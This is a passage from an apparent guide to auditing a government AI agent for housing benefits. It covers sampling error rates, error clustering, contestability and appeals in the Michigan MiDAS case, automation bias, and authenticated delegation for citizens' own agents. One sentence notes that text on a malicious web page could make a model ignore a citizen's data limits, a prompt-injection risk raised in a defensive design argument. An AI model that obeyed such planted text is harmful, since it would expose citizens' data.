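The formula in most introductory textbooks gives 1.8% to 6.2% here. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, warns that it can be unsuitable even when the sample is fairly large. Ashley, Lee and Barden, three statisticians from the US Government Accountability Office, point out in *Confidence Intervals for Proportion Estimates in Complex Samples for Performance Audits* that it works worst when the error rate is near zero, which is where audits often need it. With no errors in the sample, the textbook interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the audit had proved that the agent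 makes no errors. The Wilson interval was also one of the two best methods for yes-or-no results in a recent comparison for AI evaluations, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026).

Suppose the sample had contained no errors. If 1% of all outcomes were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. An error rate above 1% would therefore be unlikely, but a rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 200 wrong outcomes. A shortcut for this calculation is the *rule of three*, which says that after zero errors in *n* cases, the true rate could be as high as 3/*n*. O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes that the rule requires independent cases with a constant chance of error. Random selection comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but selection by the operator does not.

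### Why an agent's errors cluster

Ten of the 12 wrong outcomes involve back pay, because the agent used the same tool description in every run. Staff who follow the same faulty guidance also repeat the same error. For ten years until September 2025, British guidance for Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone, did not accurately reflect the law on averaging irregular earnings. The government is now reviewing more than 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers, according to the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026).

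The interval of 2.3% to 6.9% is valid even if errors cluster, because the auditor drew her 300 applications one by one from the whole quarter. Clustering would be a serious problem if, to save time, she had picked a few days and checked everything the agent filed on them. Ashley and colleagues quote an example in which items come in clusters of 100, and every item is wrong in a tenth of the clusters and right in the rest. An auditor who picks ten clusters at random and checks all 1,000 items has a 35% chance of finding no errors. The usual calculation would then put the error rate at no more than 0.3%, when it is 10%. The same could happen with an agent if a faulty update was live for only nine days of the quarter.

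Clustering also makes the 4% a poor forecast. If a large employer settles a pay dispute next quarter, many more applicants will have back pay, and the error rate will rise even if the agent doesn't change.

### Searching for everyone with the same mistake

The Irish sampling standard says that an auditor who notices a common feature among errors may decide to find and examine every item with that feature. The payroll register marks one-off payments, so the auditor can search all 20,000 applications for them. She finds 900 applications with one-off payments, decides each one again, and concludes that the authority wrongly refused 700 of them.

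The other 200 outcomes were right. Some applicants had incomes so low that the extra money made no difference, some told the agent about the payment, and some were ineligible for another reason.

The search also improves the overall estimate. Suppose that 14 of the 300 sampled applications had one-off payments and the other 286 did not. The ten back-pay errors were all among the 14, and the other two errors were among the 286.

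| Part of the population | Applications | Wrong outcomes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| With one-off payments | 900 | 700 | Counted |
| Without one-off payments | 19,100 | About 130 (40 to 480) | Estimated from 2 errors in 286 |
| All | 20,000 | About 830 (740 to 1,180) | Both combined |

The original sample gave a much wider range, from 460 to 1,370. She could have narrowed it about as much by checking 900 more random applications instead. But the larger sample of 1,200 would contain only about 42 of the 700 people, and the authority can't repay people the auditor hasn't identified.

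A targeted search is therefore better than a larger random sample when the auditor knows what caused a mistake, the records identify the affected cases and somebody has to correct each one. A larger random sample is better for finding mistakes she hasn't thought of. Either way, she should start with a random sample, because otherwise she might search only for the mistake that prompted the most complaints.

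A search for wrong outcomes can miss some of the people affected. UWV is correcting errors in the daily wage it uses to calculate incapacity benefits. In September, UWV (2026) announced that its first search had left out some benefits that might contain an error. The agency had told about 13,000 people that it didn't need to check their benefit, and would now tell them that it did. Under the wider criteria, about 73,000 benefits might contain an error. UWV had cleared 21,000 and expected to check the remaining 52,000 by hand.

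The housing auditor can test her search against the 286 sampled applications without one-off payments. None contained the back-pay mistake, but under the rule of three, up to about 1% of the 19,100, or around 200 people, could still have it. Some employers may have entered back pay as ordinary salary, which her search would miss. A second search for applicants whose pay jumped in a single month would find many of these cases.

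### Comparing groups of applicants

An average error rate of 4% can hide a much higher rate among people who write in a second language, have a disability or earn irregular incomes. These groups already miss out on benefits. In the Netherlands, inspectors used national statistics to find about 170,000 households that could have been claiming welfare. Their reasons for not claiming included language barriers and variable incomes (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Two in three disabled young people entitled to a top-up did not claim it, according to *Over 60,000 people don't claim top-up benefits* (DutchNews.nl, 2023).

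The sample of 300 is too small for such comparisons. A group that makes up 5% of applicants would have about 15 people in the sample, and one more error would raise its error rate by nearly seven percentage points. The table shows roughly how many cases the auditor needs from *each* group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Error rate in the first group | Error rate in the second group | Cases needed from each |
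|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 180 |
| 4% | 8% | 550 |
| 4% | 6% | 1,860 |

To get enough cases, she samples the groups separately and then weights the results by group size. Suppose 1,000 applicants used a second language and 19,000 did not, and she checks 550 from each group. She finds 44 errors in the first group (8%) and 22 in the second (4%). Adding these gives 66 errors in 1,100 cases, or 6%. The correct overall rate is 4.2%, because the second-language group is half of her sample but only 5% of all applicants.

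The agent log usually records which language someone used, but the authority may not know who has a disability, and the auditor needs a legal basis to find out. A national statistics office may be able to link the data and return only totals. The auditor can also test the agent in several languages, using fictitious applicants with identical facts.

A comparison that often goes wrong is between people who used the agent and people who chose a caseworker. Operators like it because the agent usually looks good. Suppose these were the true figures:

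| Income | Wrong outcomes with the agent | Wrong outcomes with a caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 108 of 18,000 (0.6%) | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) |
| Irregular | 720 of 2,000 (36%) | 600 of 3,000 (20%) |
| All | 828 of 20,000 (4.1%) | 606 of 5,000 (12.1%) |

The agent does worse than caseworkers both with applicants who have simple finances and with those who have complicated ones. It seems to make a third as many errors overall only because people with simple finances mostly chose the agent, while people with complicated ones went to a caseworker.

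Comparing people with similar incomes removes this distortion, but the two groups may still differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how confident they are with forms. A fairer test is to offer the agent to a random half of new applicants, then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. The first group has to include those who declined, because people who accept the offer may differ from those who decline in the same unrecorded ways.

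### Why test scores cannot replace case samples

An operator may offer the agent's score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks, as evidence that it works. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, drew up criteria for judging whether such a score tells a public body anything useful. In their view, a benchmark should:

- test meaningful tasks that build on one another, as they do in a real process
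- use realistic tasks and data, in realistic proportions
- cover work that public bodies do, or work under equally strict requirements
- report what the agent costs to run
- report whether it treats different groups fairly.

A review of 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, published before January 2026, found none that met all its criteria. Only eight benchmarks covered a public-sector process. Of the papers, 20.7% reported costs, 1.9% reported fairness, and one reported both.

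A language model classified the papers after the researchers had labelled 54 by hand to calibrate it. The model agreed poorly with people about which benchmarks tested a process. It also labelled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than people did (15.2% against 23.5%), so the count of eight may be too low. But the main finding would hold even if the model had misjudged many papers on those two criteria, provided it was right that only one paper reported both cost and fairness.

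Public bodies have since started to fill the gap. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), written for Amsterdam and other Dutch public organisations, compares more than 30 language models on quality, bias and efficiency in Dutch. *MÖVE* (2026) is a benchmark for the German public sector. Both can help an authority choose a language model, but Ms Lind's refusal also depended on a tool description, a register and the authority's rule.

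Even an excellent benchmark for housing benefits could not replace the sample of real cases. If 2 of its 200 tasks involved back pay and the agent failed both, it could still score 99%. Test applications also tend to come from a few templates. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the problems in an evaluation often come from only two to ten sources, and standard corrections for this grouping underestimate the uncertainty when there are so few sources. If developers wrote 300 test applications from six templates, the auditor may learn little more from the results than from six separate cases.

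Tests are most useful before launch, when no real cases exist, and for situations too rare to appear in a sample. After launch, the auditor should add the real cases where she found mistakes to the test set.

### Reporting the findings

A single percentage can mislead readers. UWV repeatedly stated in its annual reports that nearly 100% of its incapacity payments were correct. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *incapacity benefit warnings not picked up* (2025) concluded that tens of thousands had probably been miscalculated between 2020 and 2024. The court's later report, *no response to hike in errors at employee insurance agency* (2025), described failings in UWV's controls that had lasted for many years.

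The housing auditor should therefore report how many people each mistake affected, what they lost, and whether she counted or estimated the number. She should have decided before sampling what would make a finding *material*, meaning serious enough to require action. Seven hundred households wrongly refused help with their rent would be material under any sensible threshold, even though they are only 3.5% of applicants.

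| Finding | Strength of evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 700 people wrongly refused because of back pay | Counted | The authority decides all 700 cases again and pays what it owes |
| About 130 other wrong outcomes (40 to 480) | Estimated | The operator looks for causes, and the auditor takes a larger sample |
| About 660 entitled people who never applied (580 to 740) | Estimated, with the agent's part unclear | The authority contacts all 1,200 people the registers identified |
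| Effect of 400 unauthorised health insurance reads | Undecidable if the operator kept no versions to replay | The operator starts to keep them |

The auditor needs to report cases she can't decide separately. Suppose payroll replies were missing for 9 of the 300 sampled applications, so nobody could tell whether the outcomes were right. Leaving those cases out would reward the operator for losing records. Under the Irish standard, a financial auditor treats an item as an error if neither the planned check nor a suitable alternative is possible. Adding the nine cases to the 12 known errors would give 21 errors, or 7%, but it would be unfair to tell readers that all nine outcomes were wrong. The auditor can report that between 4% and 7% of the sample was wrong, depending on how many of the nine were errors.

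The operator may reply that a mistake was a one-off. The standard allows an auditor to treat an error as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", after she has done extra work and is highly certain that the error doesn't affect the rest of the population. For an agent, she would have to find the cause and show that it could not have affected other runs.

Remedies should reach everyone affected, including those who never complained. The British review of Carer's Allowance does much of this. The government set aside £75 million, most carers don't need to do anything, and the department reports to two parliamentary committees every six months. But the department may have deleted its records of older cases under data protection rules, so carers whose records are gone will have to come forward through an online form. Six months after the review began, a member of parliament asked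 whether the department was telling carers enough while their cases were pending (UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026)). The housing auditor should ask the authority to preserve the records of all 900 applications with one-off payments before she publishes anything.

### When to audit again

The findings cover one quarter and the software versions in use then. The auditor's report should list the changes that would make the findings out of date.

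| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or updated model | Replays of known mistakes and a new random sample |
| New instructions, tools or tool descriptions | Replays, then a check of real cases that used the changed part |
| New register fields or definitions | The comparison of definitions and any search that relied on the old fields |
| New benefit rule | Decisions on a fresh sample under that rule |
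| New benefit or group of users | A new sample, with enough cases from each group |
| Unexplained change in refusals or unfinished runs | A search for the cause, including updates the supplier didn't announce |

A change of model deserves the most caution. In Kozachek and Srivastava's test, the share of open-ended runs in which an agent produced anything ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the model. Varying the open-ended instructions made less difference, but giving the agent an explicit task had a large effect, so an operator shouldn't assume that a change of wording is minor.

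Not every small change requires a full audit. After the operator corrects the tool description, the auditor could check the next 100 applications with one-off payments. If she finds no errors, the error rate for such applications is probably below 3%, compared with 78% in the quarter she audited.

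## Checking whether citizens can challenge and correct an outcome

*Contestability* is a citizen's practical ability to learn of an outcome, understand it, challenge it before someone with power to change it, and have it corrected. A statutory right of appeal doesn't guarantee any of these. The housing authority could answer the finding of 700 wrongful refusals by saying that anyone who disagreed could have appealed, but the auditor can test whether they could have done so in practice.

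### Following 700 refusals to the end

The auditor already knows who the 700 people are, so she can count how many got through each stage. The figures are invented.

| Stage | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The citizen learns of the outcome | Notice rate: share of people who opened the notice | 630 of 700 (90%) |
| She sees the data and reasons | Share of notices that showed how the agent worked out the income | 0 of 700 |
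| She has time to act | Share of requests for review that met the deadline | 70 of 84 (83%) |
| She reaches someone with power to change the outcome | Share of accepted requests that went to a reviewer who could alter the income figure, and time to review | 56 of 70 (80%), median 41 days |
| She gets a correction | Overturn rate, and time from request to payment | 42 of 70 (60%), median 74 days |
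| Others with the same error get one too | Share of the remaining cases that the authority corrected unasked | 0 of 658 |

The auditor should first report that only 42 of the 700 people, or 6%, got their allowance. The authority could truthfully report that 90% of people opened their notices and that reviewers overturned 60% of the refusals they looked at, but neither figure shows how few people got the allowance.

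Most people dropped out between opening the notice and asking for a review. The notices gave only an average income, so a tenant would have had to work out that the total included back pay and that the rules exclude it. The auditor can check whether this explains the drop-off by showing the notice to people with back pay and asking what, if anything, is wrong with it. She then shows a second group a version that lists the three monthly figures. If far more people in the second group spot the mistake, the notice is a large part of the reason people don't ask for a review.

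Ms Lind was one of the 84 who asked for a review. Her request arrived on time and went to a clerk who could see the application form but not the payroll register. The clerk compared her recorded income of 1,450 with the limit of 1,400 and confirmed the refusal. The authority recorded this as a timely human review, although the clerk could not have corrected the income figure even if he had believed her. To find reviews like this, the auditor can ask reviewers to correct a fictitious applicant's income on a test system and see which of them can.

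### How Michigan's computer accused people of fraud

In Michigan, people who received unemployment benefit ran into trouble at every one of these stages. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide automatically whether claimants had committed fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from December 2020, describes how it worked:

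1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with what employers had reported and flagged differences.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 days on paper.
3. If she didn't answer in time, MiDAS recorded that she had knowingly misled the agency. If she did answer, some of the multiple-choice options led to the same finding, even if she also said that she had not meant to give false information.
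4. It sent notices demanding the overpaid benefit and a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, it began to collect the debt, first from her tax refunds and then from her wages.

MiDAS could not determine whether a claimant had intended to mislead anyone, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. Two of the notices to claimants had the same title and form number but different contents. The main notice explained why the agency believed it had overpaid the claimant, but not why it believed she had lied. It mentioned the 30-day limit for appeals but not that she could appeal later if she had good cause.

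Michelle Davison's case went wrong at the first stage. The post office returned a notice as undeliverable in November 2014, and she gave the agency her new address in December. The agency never sent the questionnaire again. In January it sent a new fraud determination to that address, but she says she didn't receive it and found out when the tax authorities intercepted her refund. She filed a late appeal and won in May 2017.

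Patti Jo Cahoo's case is less clear. The agency said she had been overpaid $7,095 and demanded $34,475, including the penalty. It had posted the questionnaire and notices to her online account and emailed her to check the account, so she would count as notified in its records. She said she was unaware of the questionnaire and notices, but admitted that she had sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits and saw no reason to read them. An auditor measuring a notice rate should therefore count notices that people opened, and look separately at people who had stopped using the service before the notice arrived.

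In a later ruling, *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of fraud. People also struggled to reach someone who could help. The court recounted that staff in the collections unit told callers with questions about appeals to hang up and ring a different number, because the agency had a policy against transferring calls between its freephone lines.

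### What Michigan found when it looked again

In August 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017) gives the results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% (about 34,200) |
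| The computer, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% (about 9,900) |

People often quote a higher error rate of 93%, which comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016).

A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that it had overpaid the person but that they hadn't intended fraud. Earlier that year, the state's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) described a set of reversals in which 5% of cases involved no overpayment and the agency owed a refund in 13%. For the others, a reversal still removed a fraud penalty of up to four times the overpayment.

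Redress took much longer than the accusations had. The agency began to refund more than $20.8 million after the review, but people who also wanted compensation had to sue. Their class action, *Bauserman*, lasted nearly nine years and reached the state's Supreme Court twice, according to Bridge Michigan. In 2022 that court ruled that they could receive compensation, and the state agreed to pay $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024 (State of Michigan, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). That August, more than ten years after the first automated accusations, the state was still reminding people to return the forms they needed to get paid (State of Michigan, *Deadline is Monday to return forms in lawsuit against UIA*, 2024).

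The settlement also reached far fewer people than the errors had. The agency said about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Just over 3,000 were eligible for a share. Many of the others had never paid anything, but State of Michigan (2023) also excluded anyone from whom the agency first took money before 9 March 2015. When an authority says it has compensated "everyone eligible", the auditor should also ask how many people were affected.

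For the housing agent, she should record how long each person went without the money and whether the authority did anything to help in the meantime. In a 2017 settlement, Michigan promised to send fraud determinations by post as well as email, and to continue suspending collection while an appeal was pending (State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017)). Suspending collection wouldn't help a tenant who has lost an allowance, because nothing is being collected from them. They need an interim payment, or at least a review that finishes before their landlord acts on the unpaid rent.

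### What a low appeal rate or a high overturn rate can mean

Appeals resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total. When the agency reviewed the other cases, it reversed about 70% of them. A manager who looked only at the number of appeals could have assumed that most claimants accepted the findings and missed these errors.

Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray, who studied and represented claimants, had noticed the warning signs in May 2015. Their memorandum to the federal labor department appears in conference papers compiled by Gerdes (2016), *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*. In 2014 people filed 6.4 appeals for every 100 agency decisions, compared with an average of 8.4 over the previous two decades, even though fraud findings had risen to more than five times the usual number. Shaefer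 and Gray suspected that the notices confused people, that former claimants had moved, and that some gave up when several decisions about one claim arrived together. One claimant received 20 decisions. People accused of fraud also lost access to the state's free representation at hearings. Pending appeals were 78 days old on average, against a federal standard of 30.

Overturn rates are no easier to read. Gray's law clinic said that appeals had upheld only 8% of the automated fraud findings. The agency's own figure was that judges reversed or modified 41% of its decisions in the year to September 2016, but that covered all kinds of cases. The agency added that people often produced facts at a hearing that it had never seen. If so, some reversals came from better evidence and would have been hard to avoid the first time. (The questionnaires had hardly encouraged people to explain themselves.)

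| What the statistics show | One reading | Another reading | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people appeal | Most outcomes are right | People don't know, don't understand or have given up | Decide a random sample of unappealed cases again, and ask those people why they didn't appeal |
| Reviewers overturn many outcomes | First decisions are poor | Only people with strong cases appeal, or they bring new evidence | Use the same sample, and record what changed the reviewer's mind in each reversal |
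| Reviewers overturn few outcomes | First decisions are good | Reviewers defer to them | Give reviewers cases that contain a known mistake |

An overturn rate can be judged only against the share of appeals that deserved to succeed. All 70 people whose requests the housing authority accepted for review had been wrongly refused, so the right rate was 100%. The authority reported 60%, which looked generous but meant that reviewers turned away 28 people who were entitled to the money.

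### Testing whether a reviewer reconsiders

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In Michigan's review, the agency reversed 44% of the findings that an investigator had looked at, compared with 85% of those the computer made alone. Investigators may have caught many mistakes, but they didn't receive a random sample of cases, so fraud may also have been more likely in their cases to begin with. Either way, nearly half the findings were wrong even with a person involved.

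Automation bias is only one possible explanation. Staff who decided a fraud case had to apply the same decision rules as MiDAS, including the one that treated a missing reply as fraud, so even an unbiased official would have reached the same result. The auditor should read the instructions given to reviewers before testing the reviewers for automation bias.

She should also compare how much effort it takes to agree with the system and to disagree with it. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that advised Michigan, had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree, so examiners with long queues would have quickly learned to agree. CSG also advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because doing so seemed too punitive.

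Records can show that some reviews never happened. An agency witness told the court that an examiner had made the fraud determinations against Kristen Mendyk. But the log labeled each step from pending to closed "batch", which meant the computer had made the change. Those steps took several seconds in total, between eight in the evening and one in the morning. For the housing authority, the auditor can list reviews that took under a minute, or in which the reviewer never opened the payroll record. A long review doesn't prove that anyone considered the case carefully, though, because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else.

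A better test uses cases to which the auditor knows the answer. She takes 200 closed files in which the agent had wrongly included back pay, changes the names, and mixes them with correct refusals so that a reviewer can't score well by overturning everything. Half of the 200 files, chosen at random, show the original refusal and the agent's income figure. The other half contain only the evidence. Suppose reviewers get these results:

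| What the reviewer sees | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|
| Evidence only | 71 of 100 |
| Evidence, the agent's figure and the refusal | 43 of 100 |

Seeing the agent's answer lowered the reviewers' success rate by 28 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 15 to 41. The 29 mistakes they missed without seeing it must have another cause, such as poor training in the back-pay rule. If the operator's solution is to put "a human in the loop", this test estimates what that human adds. The authority could reduce the effect of seeing the agent's answer by asking reviewers to work out the income first.

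### Whose mistake it was, and who has to show it

Ms Lind's reviewer may tell her that the wrong figure was her own, because the agent filed the form in her name and she pressed "Yes, send it" under a summary that gave her income as 1,450 euros.

| Possible source of the mistake | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ms Lind gave a false answer or ignored a clear question | The record of the conversation | The operator |
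| The agent worked out her income wrongly | The agent log and the itemised payments | The operator and the payroll register |
| The authority described its rule wrongly or overlooked something it already had | The description in use that day and the case file | The authority |

The records show that the agent requested monthly totals, never asked her about August, and worked from a tool description that didn't mention back pay. That is enough to settle her case. The service is responsible to her for the mistake, and the operator and the authority can dispute their shares of that responsibility afterwards.

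Ms Lind could not have shown any of this herself, because others hold every item in the last column. MiDAS placed the whole burden of proof on claimants, and even counted silence as proof against them. A fairer rule would require Ms Lind only to say what looks wrong and give any facts that she alone knows. The operator and the authority would then have to produce their records, and a gap in those records would not count against her. The objection is that some people would falsely claim that the agent had misunderstood them. Checking the payroll register can usually expose such a claim about income. False claims are harder to expose when only the conversation would show what the citizen said, so operators have reason to keep conversations until the time for appeals has passed.

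Whether the form binds Ms Lind depends on national law. An accountant who files a tax return within his instructions generally binds his client, but the client chose him, can question his method and can often sue him for carelessness. Ms Lind chose to use the agent, but the state wrote its instructions and she could not see them. It makes sense to treat the application as hers, so that she keeps its filing date, but to leave the figures that the agent worked out open to correction. Her approval should count for more if the agent had asked "Was any of your August pay back pay?" and she had said no.

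The auditor can't decide that legal question, but she can find out how the authority answers it in practice. She reads the agent's terms of use, then counts the reviews that failed because "the applicant supplied the figure". She also checks the date from which the authority pays corrections. If the authority took the British benefits department's approach to unreported circumstances, Ms Lind might win her review and still get no correction for the months before she mentioned the back pay.

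Citizens who try to hold suppliers responsible may wait years and get nothing. Five Michigan claimants sued several defendants, including CSG and FAST Enterprises, the company that built MiDAS. Both companies said the agency alone was responsible. In 2020 the district court let the case continue, partly because more than one party can contribute to a harm. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that the remaining plaintiffs had failed to make their case about the procedures, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The housing authority should therefore correct Ms Lind's outcome first and recover the cost from its suppliers later, if their contracts allow it.

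### When the agent never applied

Some of the roughly 660 entitled people who never applied thought the agent had applied for them. They have no decision to appeal. Depending on national law, they may be able to apply now and ask the authority to backdate the claim, demand a decision on the request they made to the agent, or complain to an ombudsman about bad service. Backdating is usually worth the most to them, so the auditor should find out whether the authority accepts the agent's failed run as good cause for a late claim.

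She can test this with fictitious applicants whose runs stop halfway, checking whether the agent clearly tells them that no application exists and gives them a dated receipt and a way to ask for a decision. The useful measures are the share of unfinished runs that produced such a message and the share of affected people who later received payments backdated to the original date. An authority that counts only appeals will record each of these failures as a case without a complaint.

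### Public registers and rights that nobody can use

Governments often answer concerns about AI by publishing lists of their systems. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in the register, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and that 24.4% of the entries didn't specify what data the system used. Entries rarely explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output, and many didn't mention that the output could be wrong. The researchers concluded that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability".

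A citizen can use the register's main fields to look up a system's name, purpose, status, developer, data sources and intended results, but not to find out how to challenge what the system did to her. One entry describes an employment insurance model that identifies cases where recalculation wouldn't change anything. If the model wrongly put someone's case in that group, she might never learn that she had missed a correction.

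Das and colleagues studied what departments wrote, and they acknowledge that this cannot show how the systems perform. Their coding also involved interpretation, and they didn't calculate how often coders agreed. A missing field doesn't prove that citizens have no remedy, because they may have one under general law.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, November 2026) cites the Canadian study and extends the question to all the rules that apply to a government's systems. It distinguishes a duty on an agency from a right that the affected person can invoke. For example, North Carolina's framework for responsible AI requires agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but states that it creates no enforceable right. If an agency fails to notify someone, that person can't use the framework to challenge the failure.

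The study covered 49 documents from 19 US states and interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI council. It found no AI-specific right in force as of September 2026 to challenge or correct a decision by the state. People who apply for public assistance there can use the ordinary appeal process, which goes from a county hearing to a state hearing and then to the courts, and they can see their file. But as Gaikwad and colleagues point out, someone who doesn't know that AI was involved has little reason to raise it. The state's July 2026 roadmap is only advisory, but it recommends disclosure in benefits cases by March 2027 and, by December 2027, staff who can escalate concerns, so part of the gap may close.

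Their four questions work well on a single register entry: who is affected, what harm does anyone track, where can a person complain, and who has authority to correct it? An entry for the housing agent might cover the first two but omit where Ms Lind can complain and who can correct the harm.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people accept an authority's power partly because they can get a credible review of its decisions. Such a review requires an accessible way to challenge a decision, an impartial reviewer and effective redress, including remedies that "fix both outcomes and rules". The housing authority's reviewers corrected the refusals of 42 people and closed each file, but nobody told the operator about the tool description. The auditor should check whether a successful appeal triggers a search for other people with the same facts, and how many days pass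 before the faulty rule or description is changed.

### Whether the agent should help citizens appeal

An agent could remove several of the obstacles that stopped people in Michigan. It could spot an unread notice, explain it in the citizen's language, track the deadline, request the file and draft the appeal. It would also have a record of which registers it had read. Without this help, someone who works two jobs may not appeal within the 30 days allowed.

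But the agent that made the mistake is poorly suited to finding it. In the earlier replays, Ms Lind's agent used the wrong income in 39 of 50 runs. If she asked it whether the refusal was right, it would probably work from the same tool description, confirm the figure and discourage her from making a good appeal. Its operator also has a reason to prefer fewer appeals, particularly if overturned decisions count against the operator's performance targets. An agent can also harm her case when it answers an authority's questions for her. Certain answers on Michigan's questionnaire led directly to a finding of fraud, and a program filling in that form would have needed to account for this.

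Many of these risks shrink if the agent that helps with the appeal has a different operator, takes its instructions from the citizen and starts from the itemised records. It should hand the case over to a human adviser when an answer could expose her to a penalty. Reviewers would need enough capacity to handle the extra appeals.

The authority could test whether this works by offering help to a random half of the people it refuses. The auditor would then take a random sample from each half, decide those cases again, and compare the share of wrongly refused people who eventually got their money. The number of appeals would be a poor measure, because an agent can file many weak ones. The 658 people still waiting don't need this test, because the authority already has their names and can correct the refusals without asking them to appeal.

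## Auditing agents that citizens bring themselves

Suppose Ms Lind uses a commercial assistant on her phone, instead of the government's agent, to apply for the housing allowance. The assistant signs in to the authority's website as her, fills in the form and submits an average income of 1,450 euros. The authority refuses her as before, but the auditor now has no contract under which to demand the log of the run, because no public body hired the company behind the assistant.

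### What an auditor loses

A government has no say over an outside agent's model or prompt and, as Parazzoli and Monge point out, cannot test the agent before launch. It also cannot tell whether the citizen meant to submit what arrived in her name.

The authority may not know that software was involved. Many websites use the OAuth 2.0 standard, which lets a program access someone's account with a *token*, a piece of data that works like a temporary pass. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, explains that OAuth assumes a human user. An agent that uses OAuth without modification either replays the user's token or holds a fixed key that gives it far too much access. If the assistant replays Ms Lind's token, the authority's log will show only that Ms Lind signed in at 10:02.

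The authority could still have contributed to the mistake. The assistant may have taken the income rule from the authority's public web page, which may not mention back pay. If applications from several companies' assistants all include back pay, the page is the most likely common cause.

Some oversight bodies, such as data protection authorities, can order the company directly to supply information, and consumer regulators may also have powers over it. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, guidance from Britain's competition regulator makes businesses responsible for their AI agents even when a third party designed them, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaches of consumer law. But a fine would not get Ms Lind her allowance. If she runs a downloaded model on her own laptop, she is the operator, and there is no company to ask for information.

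### What the authority's own records still show

The auditor can examine everything on the authority's side of the boundary.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Web server logs, including rejected requests | When each request arrived, how far it got and why the site turned it away | Whether a person or a program sent it |
| Login records | Who signed in, and any permission she had given an agent | What she told the agent |
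| The form as received, with earlier attempts | The figures, and whether they changed after an error message | Where the figures came from |
| The public page and form wording in use that day | What an agent could have learned about the rule | Whether the agent read it |
| Decisions and reviews | How the authority treated each case | Which cases involved an agent |

The last gap makes it hard to compare how the authority treats cases from agents and from people. Very fast form-filling or a letter that reads like a chatbot's work may suggest an agent, but neither is a reliable sign. Even a perfect list of agent cases wouldn't be enough to show whether the authority treats them differently, because people who use agents may have different problems from those who don't.

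A controlled test avoids both difficulties. The auditor writes 100 valid complaints in an ordinary person's style and a second version of each in a chatbot's style, with the same facts and length. Each reviewer sees only one version of a complaint. Suppose reviewers uphold 68 of the ordinary versions and 52 of the chatbot-style ones. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 29, so reviewers seem to be penalizing people for using a chatbot. The auditor should run the same test with invalid complaints, since polished writing might also persuade reviewers to accept a weak case.

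### How authenticated delegation works

An authority could learn much more if agents arrived with proof of who sent them. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to provide it by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard that many "sign in with" buttons use. For Ms Lind, it would work like this:

1. **The citizen's identity.** She signs in to an identity provider, such as the national login service. It issues a signed ID token that says who she is.
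2. **The agent's identity.** She registers her assistant with the same provider. The assistant gets its own token, with a unique identifier and, if useful, details of its maker, abilities and limits.
3. **The scope.** She writes, "Apply for my housing allowance, but stay out of my health records." A model turns this into a precise list of permitted services and data, and she checks it.
4. **The expiry and the signature.** She signs a *delegation token* that refers to the other two tokens and contains the scope, an end date and an address where anyone can check whether she has withdrawn it.
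5. **The check.** The assistant presents its tokens to the authority, which verifies the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together, and checks the scope, the end date and any withdrawal before it allows the action.
6. **The revocation.** If Ms Lind changes her mind, she withdraws the token. The authority has to check again at the next request, or the withdrawal will have no effect.

The third step is needed because ordinary language is too vague to enforce. A phrase such as "sensitive data" means different things in different places, and text on a malicious web page could cause a model to ignore it. Conventional software can enforce a fixed list of registers, even against a manipulated model. South and colleagues leave open how reliably a model can translate a citizen's wishes into such a list, and the citizen may miss an error when she checks it.

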